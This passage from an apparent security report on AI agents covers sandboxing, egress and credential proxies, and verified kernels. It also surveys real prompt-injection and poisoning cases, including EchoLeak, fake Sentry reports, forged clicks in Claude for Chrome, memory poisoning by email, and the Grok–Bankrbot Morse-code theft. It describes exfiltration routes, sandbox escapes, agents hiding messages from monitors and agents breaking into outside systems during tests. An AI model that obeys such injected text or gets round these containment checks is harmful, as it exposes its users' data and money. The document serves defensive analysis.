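A test at Anthropic suggests that this assumption is reasonable. InfoQ (2026) reports that a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch cloud account credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter for injected text would have found nothing, and a provenance label would have marked the request as trusted. A limit on which files the agent could open, or which addresses it could contact, would have stopped the theft.

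### One office, two networks

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, divide an agent's software into an orchestrator and a worker. The orchestrator sends text to the model and issues its tool calls, and the worker is the environment where most of the tools run. In a flat network, both might share one computer that can connect to everything in the office:

```
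      model
        |
  agent's computer   (orchestrator, worker, memory, all passwords)
        |
  office network ------ mail server
        |-------------- accounts database
        |-------------- colleagues' computers
        |-------------- internet
```

A segmented network gives each part its own place and allows only the connections shown:

```
  user's approvals
        |
   orchestrator ------- model
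        |-------------- memory service
        |-------------- credential proxy ------ mail server, bank
        |
      worker ---------- egress proxy ---------- allowed sites
```

If an invoice causes the agent to download and run a program the attacker wrote, as often happened in CAISI's tests, the program runs on the worker.

| What the attacker wants | Flat network | Segmented network |
|---|---|---|
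| Passwords | The program copies them from the computer | The worker holds none |
| Old email and accounts | It can read all of them | It can read only the files sent to the worker for this task |
| A false preference in memory | It writes to the memory directly | It can only return text to the orchestrator, which may still ask the memory service to save it |
| Other computers | It can attack any of them | It has no connection to them |
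| A way to send data out | It can use any address | It can use only the allowed sites |
| Control after a restart | It alters the agent's own software | It disappears when the owner deletes the worker |

Even in the segmented network, the attacker gets today's invoices and can send false information to the orchestrator. How much more they get depends on how well each barrier works.

### Isolated execution

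The worker usually runs in a container or a virtual machine. A container keeps a program's files and processes apart from the rest of the computer but shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel. In its deployment guide for Claude Code, Anthropic warns that a flaw in a shared kernel could let a program escape, and suggests a separate virtual machine for owners who can't accept that risk. For Claude Cowork, whose users are less likely to judge commands safely, Anthropic originally ran the agent in a full virtual machine, according to InfoQ.

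Isolation often fails for simple reasons. Pasquini and colleagues gained some form of access to the operator's own computer through 10 of the 12 agents they examined. Three of those agents had no sandbox, and several others ran in containers with more permissions than their tools needed.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Nobody had hijacked these agents, but the cases show that isolation can fail when people set it up incorrectly.

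### Limits on outgoing traffic

Egress control restricts which outside addresses a system may send data to. With an allow-list, all the worker's traffic goes through an egress proxy, a separate program that refuses any address not on the list. The proxy must run outside the worker, and the worker must not be able to edit the list. If the list contains only Northgate's website and a file-sharing service, the attacker's program can't upload invoices to the attacker's own server.

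An allowed site can also carry data out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes a service that runs agents on software projects, points out that a hijacked agent could hide a secret in a public comment on GitHub itself, which the service can hardly block. Similarly, the attacker could open an account with the office's file-sharing service and have the agent upload the invoices there. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of a post that Anthropic published in May 2026, lists data leaving through approved domains among Anthropic's security incidents.

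An allow-list may also check less than the owner thinks. By default, the proxy for Claude Code's sandbox relies on the site name that the program inside supplies, and it doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could use this to reach a site that isn't on the list. A proxy that decrypts traffic could, for instance, allow uploads only to the office's own file-sharing account, but it could also read everything the agent sends.

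No proxy stops every leak. GitHub's threat model leaves out covert channels, which carry information in something that looks harmless, such as the timing of requests. As with CaMeL's retries, a channel that leaks one bit at a time can eventually reveal a whole key, so it is safer to keep the key out of the worker.

### Credentials the agent never sees

According to VentureBeat, the agent in most business deployments carries login tokens, so an attacker who takes over the agent gets the tokens too. A credential proxy avoids this. The orchestrator sends the proxy a request without a password. The proxy checks the request against its rules, adds the password, forwards the request to the mail server or bank, and returns only the answer.

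GitHub's service runs a gateway of this kind for the agent's tools in a separate container, and uses a second proxy for calls to the language model. The advantage, as Anthropic explains, is that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whatever the cause. This applies to a careless user or a model that finds an unexpected workaround as well as an attacker.

The proxy keeps the mail password from a hijacked office agent, but the agent can still forward an invoice because the proxy adds the password to any request that passes the rules. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The attacker is still worse off than with a stolen password, which works from anywhere until someone changes it. Misuse through the proxy ends when the owner stops the agent, and the proxy can log every request. Preventing the misuse requires the same checks on recipients and amounts as any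 other tool call.

The proxy is also a good target because it holds all those passwords. A PolicyLayer blog post recommending dedicated gateways quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that "the software you build yourself is often the weakest". Anthropic's home-made proxies and allow-lists failed under attack, while standard virtual machines and containers withstood it. PolicyLayer is a vendor with an obvious reason to repeat this, but the experience is Anthropic's own, and it is a good argument for keeping a proxy small and not writing it in a hurry.

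### Separate networks for the model, the tools and the memory

A language model only has to receive and return text, so the machine that runs it needs no route to the bank. The memory service has to accept new notes and answer searches, but only for the orchestrator. The worker, where an attacker's program is most likely to run, needs no route to either.

These barriers control who can connect but don't check whether a message is true. The false claim about forwarding invoices can travel from the worker to the orchestrator as ordinary text, and from there to the memory service, using only connections that the owner allowed. The separate network does help if every note has to pass through the orchestrator, because the owner then has a single place to attach provenance labels and require approval.

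### Messages between agents

Companies with several agents also have to secure the messages between them. If each agent signs its messages with a secret key, the receiver's software can verify who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. Numbering the messages prevents an attacker from resubmitting an old payment request. OpenAI's guidance for businesses says security teams must also verify on whose behalf an agent acts. A payment request should therefore identify the user who asked for it, in a form the agent can't forge.

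A valid signature doesn't show that the sender is still working for its user. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, the coordinator that passed on an injected instruction was a genuine part of the system, so its signature would have been valid. Authentication blocks messages from outsiders, but defending against a hijacked agent inside the system requires labels or separate channels for data.

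Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that agents can hide information in messages that look ordinary even to a monitor that sees all of them. Fixed message formats leave less room for this.

Injections can spread from agent to agent, and a simple model shows how this depends on the number of connections. If a hijacked agent writes to $k$ others, and each message has a chance $p$ of hijacking its receiver, the agent hijacks $kp$ others on average. An injection will die out if $kp$ is below 1 and may keep spreading if it is above 1. When $p$ is 2%, the threshold is 50 connections. Real agents differ from one another and exchange many messages, so the exact figure is unreliable, but an agent that only needs to write to the accounts department shouldn't be able to write to the whole company.

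### Signed updates and rollback

An attacker who can replace the software in the orchestrator or a proxy can switch off all the other protections. To prevent this, the developer signs each release with a private key, and the machine installs only releases with a valid signature. In a system that keeps learning, new weights, skills and permission rules also need signatures. The owner keeps earlier signed versions to restore if a new one turns out to be bad.

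The signature shows who released an update, not whether the update is safe. A provider that trains a model on poisoned votes will sign new weights that contain the resulting bad behaviour. Rollback is also risky, because an attacker who can trigger it could restore an old version with a known flaw. The machine should refuse older versions unless the owner authorises one from outside the agent.

### The 2015 Jeep demonstration

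Tests on vehicles are useful here because they asked a very clear question: can someone who takes over a minor component reach the controls?

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter was driving it on a highway. They disabled the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). Miller (2019) writes in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* that they could also control the steering and brakes at speed, and could have attacked any of 1.4 million vehicles from his living room.

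In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe how they got into a car through its head unit, which contains the radio. The head unit was connected to both of the networks that carry messages between the car's computers. The steering was not on a physically separate network, and it responded to electronic commands because features such as automatic parking depend on them.

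The Jeep's one barrier was a gateway chip that prevented the head unit from sending driving commands directly. But the gateway accepted new software without verifying it, so the researchers reprogrammed the gateway. Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have gone beyond taking over the head unit if the gateway had verified its updates. Other researchers later got past a gateway in a Tesla Model S in the same way, and Tesla then added code signing.

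Nothing in the car raised an alarm either. Miller and Valasek attacked it successfully hundreds of times and reprogrammed its computers tens of times, but it never reported a problem to the manufacturer. CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about software flaws, noted that an attack could cause serious or fatal injury. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

An office agent would have the same weakness if the worker could update the rules in the credential proxy. The two networks would look separate in a diagram, but an attacker could join them with one extra step.

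### HACMS and the seL4 kernel

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether formally verified software could protect vehicles from hackers. Such software comes with a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that it meets its specification.

At the start of the programme, a red team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the team could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

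The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies the aircraft, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software in four steps:

1. They moved all the existing software into a virtual machine running on seL4, a verified kernel. This made nothing safer by itself.
2. They split the software between several virtual machines, with narrow connections between them.
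3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as communications and encryption, as small separate components. The camera software stayed in a virtual machine with ordinary Linux.
4. They worked out what the complete system could guarantee, given that the parts were separate.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it provides only the most basic services, such as memory and message passing. It has about 10,000 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing it took about two person-years, while proving it correct took another 11 and about 480,000 lines of proof. One of the theorems is called integrity. In simplified form, it says

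$$(i,j) \notin W \;\Rightarrow\; s'_j = s_j$$

where $W$ lists which components may change which others, and $s_j$ and $s'_j$ are the data of component $j$ before and after component $i$ does something. If $W$ doesn't let the camera software change the flight commands, then nothing the camera software does can change them. A second theorem, authority confinement, says that no component can ever gain more authority than the policy gives it.

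#### An attack from inside

DARPA then gave the red team root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition, as though an earlier attack had already succeeded. The team again had six weeks and all the source code, but it couldn't break out of the partition or disrupt the vehicle. The researchers ran the same test on a small quadcopter. When the red team attacked from on board during a flight, it destroyed the camera application, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working.

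In February 2017, the helicopter was attacked in flight with rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe operation. According to DARPA, two test pilots were on board.

This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary failed attack, because the red team had every advantage except control of the flight computer, and the proof also covers attacks that nobody tried. The test checked whether the proof's assumptions held in a real aircraft.

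The HACMS programme assumed that the hardware was correct and did not try to stop radio jamming, and the proofs for seL4 don't cover leaks through timing. Assumptions can also be wrong. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a verified compiler in which a researcher found bugs, all in parts that were assumed correct in the original proof. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents a new attack model as a threat to the HACMS approach.

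### What carries over to systems that learn

The integrity theorem holds whatever software runs inside a component, whether an old camera driver, malware, or a language model that keeps learning. In principle, the owner of an office agent could prove once that the worker can't change the payment limits. The proof would still hold however much the worker learned, unless the permitted connections changed or one of the proof's assumptions was false. Engineers are still extending the method to autonomous systems, and Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration of seL4 with its software for autonomous air missions.

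Nobody can give a similar proof that the learned part will make good decisions, because a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. "The camera software never changes the flight commands" is exact, whereas "the agent pays the invoices that its user would want to pay" is not. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* says that the usual mathematical guarantees for learning mostly assume simple settings, such as independent examples drawn from one unchanging source, and require impractical amounts of data even then. An attacker who chooses what to send the agent breaks that assumption.

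In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) similarly warn that autonomous systems may learn unsafe behaviour, and that any assurance is useful only in the setting it was made for. A test of last month's office agent is therefore weaker evidence about this month's agent, even if the separation around it hasn't changed.

The helicopter was also an easier case because it could fly without its camera, so the engineers could accept losing the camera to an attacker. An office agent can't handle invoices without its model, and the model's output has to affect payments somehow.

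HACMS's handling of camera data is more useful here. The mission software checks this data before using it. The engineers also added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides any command that would take the aircraft outside a set area. Like a payment limit on an office agent's bank account, the geofence works without judging whether a command is sensible, so a hijacked aircraft could still go to the wrong place inside the fence.

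*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that the approach becomes less useful if the system's structure changes while it runs, or if security depends on large trusted components. An agent changes its own structure when it installs tools or opens new connections, which is a strong reason to require approval from outside the agent for both.

### A design for an agent that is already compromised

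Pasquini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language-model agents. The agents they studied look for security flaws by attacking computer systems, so they must read material from hostile machines. The researchers assume that a determined attacker will eventually be able to run any program on the worker. They therefore treat the worker as malicious from the start and design the rest of the system on that assumption.

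The worker holds no secrets, and the owner should regard everything in it as public. The orchestrator keeps the keys and runs on a separate network. It also runs as few tools as possible, because each one could give an attacker a way in. Even a tool that only saves reports needs to check the file name, or it might overwrite one of the orchestrator's files.

Only two channels connect the worker and the orchestrator. One carries commands and their results, and the orchestrator must treat the results as hostile data and never execute them. The other carries finished files into an isolated folder, where software or a person can inspect them. The researchers advise against ordinary shared folders because one program file in the wrong place could let an attacker's changes outlast the worker. All outside traffic goes through an egress proxy, and only the user can approve changes to its rules.

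Each tool that needs more permissions than the rest gets its own privileged worker, where the model can't run code and can only fill in a few fixed fields. The paper's example is a network scanner that leaves out the option for running scripts. The office agent could have a payment worker that accepts only a supplier from the contact list, an amount and an invoice number.

Pasquini and colleagues see little value in filtering individual commands inside the ordinary worker, because the worker contains nothing worth protecting and the owner will soon discard it. This reasoning applies less to an office agent, whose worker has to open confidential invoices. The owner can reduce the loss from a hijacking by sending the worker only the files each task needs.

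The researchers derived this design from flaws in 12 existing agents and don't report testing attacks on a finished version, so it has much weaker support than HACMS. They also work for Cracken, a company that has an AI security product. But most of the design consists of removing connections and secrets, which helps regardless of how any particular model behaves.

The researchers acknowledge two gaps. An attacker who controls the worker can still use it for anything the network rules allow, and the design doesn't solve memory poisoning. A person can review new skills, which are infrequent, but can't realistically review every new memory. They know of no automatic check that could reliably replace human review, so they recommend sharing as little memory as possible between jobs.

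A system that is supposed to learn from its work will learn less if it follows this advice. The office agent's owner could instead delete the worker after every task but let some labelled notes through to the memory service. The owner would then rely on the mail proxy's recipient rules to block any email that a false note leads to.

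## Hijacking observed in deployed products

Reports about hijacked products often mix three kinds of evidence. A demonstrated flaw is one that researchers have proved by hijacking a real product, for example by getting a copy of the office agent to forward a dummy invoice. Malicious content in the wild is text on a live website or in real email that is meant to hijack agents, such as the false claim about forwarding if it appeared in a real inbox. Confirmed harm means that an attacker hijacked a product and somebody suffered for it, which for the office agent would require a real invoice to reach the outsider.

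### Tay: confirmed harm, but uncertain learning

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It withdrew Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. The messages harmed the people Tay insulted and damaged Microsoft's reputation. Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction*, and said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

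Tay showed that strangers can steer a public chatbot within hours, but it is poor evidence about online learning. People often cite it as a system that learned bad behaviour from its users, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI lists it as a case of poisoning. However, many of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to "repeat after me", which a program can do without learning anything. Tay also wrote some offensive replies of its own, which might have come from earlier conversations or from the public data Microsoft built it on. Lee didn't explain what the vulnerability was or how Tay stored what users told it.

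### EchoLeak: a demonstrated flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which let an outsider steal confidential data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack had to get past several boundaries in turn:

1. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let the email through because its text seemed to address a human reader.
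2. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and put it in the same input as internal documents.
3. The injected text got Copilot to put confidential data into a web address in its answer. A filter that removed outside links missed this one.
4. The employee's browser tried to load an image from that address automatically, which would send the data out.
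5. The browser had a list of permitted sites, but the list included a Microsoft service that could pass the request on to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. Two of the failed boundaries were filters that relied on recognising malicious text. A provenance label would have helped at the second step, because the software could have refused to load external content in an answer that drew on a stranger's email. The email could also sit in the mailbox until the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve it, so the mailbox worked like a poisoned memory even though Copilot had learned nothing.

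### Agentjacking: a demonstrated flaw, tested on real companies

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. The reports come from visitors' browsers, so the key for submitting them is public and anyone can send a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described how, when a developer asks a coding agent to fix the errors in Sentry, the agent may mistake text in a false report for Sentry's own advice and run the attacker's program with the developer's permissions.

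Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a false report. Each is at risk only if one of its agents reads the reports. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet also confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets and succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet's own wording is ambiguous, because it refers both to "controlled testing" and to agents that ran its code at organisations as large as a Fortune 500 company. Neither account mentions any victims of criminal attacks.

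The attack worked because strangers can write into a tool that the agents trust. Agents ran the code even when the researchers had told them to ignore untrusted data. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem on 3 June, but SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) describes a broader fix as difficult. Tenet also released its own tool. A stronger fix would label the parts of a report that an outsider could have written, and require approval before the agent runs any program suggested there.

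### The four demonstrations of July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covered four pieces of research. One was a working exploit against a production agent, and a second arguably was too. The other two were a model that researchers had poisoned themselves and a survey that did not attack any system. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) overstated the article's account by stating that four teams had "shipped working exploits against production agents".

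Manifold Security demonstrated a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, that start when the user clicks. It didn't check that a person had made the click, so another browser extension could forge one. In May, Anthropic had responded to a related flaw by limiting outside callers to those nine tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold found the gap still open eight versions after its report. By default, the assistant asks the user before acting, but a user who has switched that off gets no warning. The fix is to verify that the click is genuine. Better training against injections wouldn't help, since Manifold reproduced the flaw with three different Claude models, as TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports.

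A second team demonstrated memory poisoning by email, using its own inbox connected to an agent through Google sign-in. The emails passed ordinary spam filters. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to long-term memory without telling the user. *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor* (Callahan, 2026) gives a success rate of 87.5%, which may refer to a different part of the tests. The attack crossed the boundary between reading a message and saving a memory. The Next Web suggests recording where data came from and asking before the agent writes to memory, but reports no finished fix. Radware had already demonstrated a related problem in ChatGPT's connectors and memory in January, which eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026) describes as a possible persistent spy in a user's account.

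Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at Semgrep poisoned a model that anyone can download. It took about an hour and less than £75, and ten training examples were enough to make the model write code with a hidden security hole. This demonstrates a flaw in how people obtain models, since a company that downloads weights has almost no way to inspect them for such behaviour, and a signature wouldn't reveal it.

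PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Slack. In six weeks, 931 (37%) changed. Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already in use, and the Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, including four that can destroy data. Nobody hijacked anything, so this belongs in none of the three grades. But a connector that its owner approved in June may have been quite different by August. The obvious remedy is to ask the owner for approval again whenever a connector gains a tool.

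### Manus, Kiro and ChatGPT: more demonstrated flaws

In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported on Manus, an agent that can read Gmail and run code. Manus recognised ordinary injections and warned the user, but researchers at Salt Labs used an unusual encoding to disguise a harmless test program in an email. Manus ran the program to find out what the text said, and warned the user afterwards.

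The system failed to separate reading an email from executing it, and its check came too late to prevent execution. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it can no longer be exploited, but the published account doesn't explain the repair. A general fix would be to decode such text only in an isolated worker.

Adversa AI lists another case relevant to systems that change themselves. Researchers at Intezer found that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, rewrite its own configuration and start a server that the attacker controlled. Kiro had no firm boundary between its work and its own settings. Version 0.11.130 contains a fix. Adversa also summarises a review of seven sandbox escapes in coding agents. The agents usually wrote files that trusted software outside the sandbox later ran, rather than breaking out directly. Pasquini and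 colleagues advised against shared folders because of this danger.

In July, Zenity disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's Agent Builder that let an attacker create a new agent in an employee's account when the employee clicked a phishing link. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* explains that the agent inherited the employee's access to email and files and could keep working long after the click. The software did not check that the employee wanted the agent, a flaw OpenAI has since fixed.

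### What scans of the web have counted

The largest academic survey of hidden instructions on live websites, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), suggests that most aren't attempts at theft. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive for nearly 4,000 known phrases. More than half of the matches were innocent, such as articles about prompt injection. Checking the matches left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million, across 285 of 24.8 million hosts. More targeted searches brought the total to 15,387 injections.

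Site operators placed 81% of the archived injections themselves. Many seem meant to annoy or detect AI crawlers, and the most common template tells a model to return random numbers. Users added fewer than 2%, in places like comments. That small share matters most to the office agent's owner because it shows strangers writing instructions into other people's pages. The survey could miss a great deal, because a false statement about where to send invoices contains no suspicious phrase, and private email isn't in a web archive.

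The researchers also tested whether models would obey the injections, in 5,200 trials where 13 models had to summarise pages. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. These laboratory tests used real injections, but they don't show that any deployed agent obeyed one.

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes an April 2026 study by the security company Forcepoint that counted ten payloads on ten sites. They included separate instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, delete files, and reveal a secret key. Others look more like jokes or advertising, such as a request for a poem about corn and a hidden paragraph promoting the site owner's consulting. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the post contains no example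 of an agent obeying.

He also says that instructions sending users to a particular website are among the most widely deployed. Khodayari and colleagues found a similar template 1,262 times, but all on a single host, so counting injections instead of sites can make one person's repeated use of a template look widespread.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July, has stronger evidence of criminal intent. A fake documentation page instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence, by card or cryptocurrency, to fix an error. Ten linked code repositories led to similar sites. A second campaign tried to make models recommend a fake version of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service.

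Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and tested it in a sandbox with 26 models, four of which paid. In the other test, no model trusted the fake DeBank site when it also had the real one for comparison, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each made a mistake without the real one. The agent needed a rule about whom it could pay, because a $3 charge fits under most spending limits.

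It is unknown whether any real agent paid. The scammer's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and SC Media confirms that none matched. The page also targeted human developers. Even so, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists "financial losses" as a result. Zscaler itself describes the sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". A reader who relied on either phrase would mistake malicious content for confirmed harm.

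### Companies that plant recommendations in memory

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a commercial version of memory poisoning in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requests a summary, but it may also include an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 prompts with such instructions from 31 ordinary businesses, including a security company, across 14 industries.

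Microsoft found this manipulative content in real use, but it counted only attempts. It didn't establish how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone received a biased recommendation because of it. The attempts blur the boundary between words the user typed and words a website entered for them, so a provenance label that trusts everything in the user's message would make the problem worse.

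Microsoft said it had added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier. Users can look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. A planted memory may be hard to spot, though, because "prefers this supplier" is the kind of note a useful assistant would keep. A better default would be for the assistant to show any pre-filled request in full and ask before saving a preference from it.

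### Thefts through Bankr: confirmed harm

The clearest case of stolen money in 2026 involved two AI systems on the social network X. Bankrbot makes cryptocurrency trades that people request in ordinary language, and it had created a wallet for the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. An attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. Grok's public reply contained a command to Bankrbot, which carried it out and sent the attacker tokens worth about $200,000.

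The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that 80% of the money was returned. The wallet could make the transfer because it held a membership token that unlocked extra permissions. According to The Insider, the wallet already had the token, but Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the attacker sent it as a gift. If the attacker did send it, a stranger could raise an agent's permissions without its owner doing anything.

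The same basic failure occurred in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, where one agent's output became another agent's instruction. Bankr had previously blocked commands from Grok's replies but left the block out of its newest version. It has since restored the block. Repeating old attacks on every new version would probably have caught the omission.

Two weeks later, on 19 May, Bankr confirmed that an attacker had got into 14 wallets, and promised to repay the users. Hijacking has not been confirmed as the cause. Yu Xian of the security firm SlowMist attributed the breach to the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) shows that his post quoted this diagnosis from a reply by Bankrbot, the compromised product. One victim saw no sign of another login and suspected that the attacker had obtained the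 private keys some other way, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). Estimates of the loss range from at least $170,000 to $440,000, the amount in wallets that Yu linked to the attacker.

### Why cases don't give a rate

Suppose attackers make $A$ attempts, a share $p$ of them succeed, and the public learns about a share $d$ of the successes. The number of known cases is then

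$$R = A \times p \times d$$

Two known thefts could be the result of 20 attempts with a 10% success rate, if every theft was reported. They could equally be the result of 20,000 attempts with a 1% success rate, if only one in a hundred of the 200 thefts was reported. Case reports give only $R$, the number of known thefts, because nobody counts the failed attempts or the thefts that no one noticed.

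The cases that become public aren't typical either. Anyone can look up a transfer on a blockchain, so the Bankr thefts were hard to hide. An invoice forwarded to an outsider leaves no public trace, and the owner may never connect it to an email from a month earlier.

Much of the research into these hijackings comes from companies that sell defences against them, including Tenet, Zscaler, Forcepoint and Zenity. They therefore have a reason to publish attacks that worked and to prefer the larger of two numbers. Their findings can still be correct, and fixes by the vendors of the affected products are independent evidence that several of the flaws were real. Those vendors, however, have an incentive to understate the harm when they say that no customer was affected.

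Some headlines about stolen money describe experiments, which don't add to the count of victims. For example, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) covers a November study from Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten models got around users' policies to lift spending caps.

### Boundaries in products and in experiments

Experiments cover some of these failures well. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, noticed that every attack in a run of product disclosures from August 2025 began with untrusted content reaching a language model, which is also how an AgentDojo test begins. Other failures fall outside the usual tests:

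| Boundary that failed | Products | Coverage in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Between data and instructions | Copilot, coding agents reading Sentry | Good: AgentDojo and the Gray Swan competition test it directly |
| Between reading and remembering | The agent in the July email study | Good: MemoryDojo follows the text into later sessions |
| Between one agent's output and another's instructions | Grok and Bankrbot | Some: the tests of multi-CaMeL |
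| Between a real user and a forged one | Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's Agent Builder, "Summarize with AI" buttons | Little: most benchmarks assume that the user's request is genuine |
| Between the agent's work and its own settings | Kiro | Little: most benchmark tools can't change the agent |
| Between an old version's protections and a new one's | Bankrbot | Almost none: a benchmark tests one version at a time |

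The forged click in Claude for Chrome made the attacker's request seem to come from the user. Even a model that resisted every injection in AgentDojo would still read the user's email for the attacker. CaMeL would have the same problem, because it also trusts the user's request. Product testers therefore need to attack the buttons, links and update process as well as the model.

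## What experts, standards bodies and the law require

Government agencies, industry bodies and lawmakers have begun to set out how companies should build and run agents. Their guidance is good evidence of what experienced people consider prudent. But it rarely comes with tests of the measures it recommends, and even a control that every document recommends may fail against a capable attacker.

### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

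The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that these attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

He argues that a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so nothing inside it separates data, such as an email, from instructions, such as the user's request. He sees training, markers and detectors as attempts to add that missing distinction.

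He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after Hardy's confused deputy. Designers should assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can use any of its tools, and should limit those tools. He writes that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The opposing view is that training can make successful attacks rare enough for many uses. Its best support comes from recent test results, such as Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios in which no attack got past Opus 5 and its extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is also fairly optimistic. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), it describes research on prompt injection as "still maturing" and expects repeated rounds of simulated attack and training to make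 models more robust.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends fixed limits outside the model's reasoning, which is also David C's main recommendation. CAISI stresses that participants in the Gray Swan competition hijacked every model at least once.

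The two sides therefore agree on most of the engineering but differ on how much an owner can safely delegate to a well-trained model. David C's argument shows that the model contains no guaranteed boundary, but not how often a particular model will fail. Tests can measure the failure rate, but only for the attacks they include.

Whether a failure rate is low enough also depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an office agent receives 50 attacks a year, and each has a 0.2% chance of success, the rate for one attempt on Opus 5 in the later Gray Swan benchmark. The owner can expect one hijack every ten years. If the bank limits the agent's payments to £500 in total, the expected loss is £50 a year. If the agent can empty an account holding £200,000, the expected loss rises to £20,000 a year.

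A hijack does more harm when it stores a false preference in memory, and real attackers may do better than a benchmark's fixed attacks. Both are reasons to lean towards the NCSC's view when an agent has a long memory and wide access.

David C also fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection by putting language models into most of their software before designing for prompt injection. SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years, and attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches.

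### What the main documents ask for

Besides the Frontier Model Forum, the two main sources of general guidance are NIST and OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks.

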